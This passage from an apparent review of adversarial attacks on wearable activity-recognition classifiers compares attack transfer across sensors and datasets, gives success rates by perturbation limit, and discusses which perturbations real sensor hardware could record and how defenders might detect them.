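Sah and Ghasemzadeh attribute the high transfer rates between wrist and chest to the short distance between the sensors. They also argue that attacks transfer when the target classifier does well on the source's clean data. The second explanation adds little here, because the chest classifier labelled only 24% of wrist windows correctly, barely more than the 19% and 20% for the other two pairs. The rates might also be high because the chest classifier gives the target label, "sitting", to many signals unlike its training data.

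**Different datasets.** The success of untargeted attacks depended heavily on the size limit. These are the best results of five attacks at each limit:

| Limit per reading (ε) | UCI HAR to MHEALTH | Daily Log to UCI HAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 1% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 83% |

Targeted attacks never succeeded when transferred from UCI HAR to MHEALTH, and succeeded at most 12% of the time from Daily Log to UCI HAR. Across all four kinds of experiment, targeted success ranged from 0% to 80% and fell sharply as the two datasets became less alike.

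An attacker without the wearer's data has to accept an unpredictable wrong label, make large changes, or find data from a similar device in a similar position. Large changes should be easy to detect when the limit is 0.9, which lets each reading move by almost half of the range. Chathoth and Lee's generator, for example, made much larger changes when it had to learn from separate data.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh recommend that designers keep their training data private. This makes an attack harder but doesn't rule one out, since an attacker can still train an imitation of the model on the device's outputs.

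### Which perturbations could a real sensor record?

A disturbance from outside has to pass through the sensor's hardware, which rules out many of the perturbations that attacks compute.

Filters before and after sampling tend to weaken a perturbation most when it changes sign at every reading, because that is the highest frequency the sampling rate can represent. Rounding by the sensor can also erase very small changes.

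FGSM, PGD and C&W compute a perturbation from the complete window, but by the time a live window is complete, its first readings have passed. A live attacker therefore has to predict the movement or prepare one perturbation that works on many windows. The attacker also may not know when a window starts. If a 5 Hz perturbation arrives a tenth of a second late, it is inverted and adds where it should subtract. The same delay shifts a 1 Hz perturbation by only a tenth of a cycle.

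**Control over channels.** Moving or turning a device changes several channels at once, in proportions set by physics. Outside interference may affect only one sensor, but it doesn't necessarily let the attacker set each of that sensor's axes separately.

These limits favour slow, simple perturbations, which pass through filters and still work when their timing is off. Smoothness tests miss these perturbations, so a defender who expects tampering at the sensor would do better to check whether the sensors agree with each other instead.

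Some computed perturbations could not occur even in stored signals. When Sah and Ghasemzadeh compared different models, they altered 45 summary statistics of each window instead of its readings. Changing statistics separately can produce combinations that no signal could have, such as a mean above the maximum. The high transfer rates between models may therefore overstate what an attacker could do with real readings. In their other three experiments, they altered the readings.

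There is much less evidence from real hardware than from recordings. The hardware evidence includes the physical ECG attack with off-the-shelf hardware and the phone detector of Tharayil and colleagues, which was not tested against adversarial perturbations. Kurniawan, Sah and Ghasemzadeh, Kim and colleagues, and Sokerin and colleagues all altered stored recordings. Their results apply most directly to an attacker who can change data after the sensor records it. None includes a false-alarm rate from days of ordinary wear.
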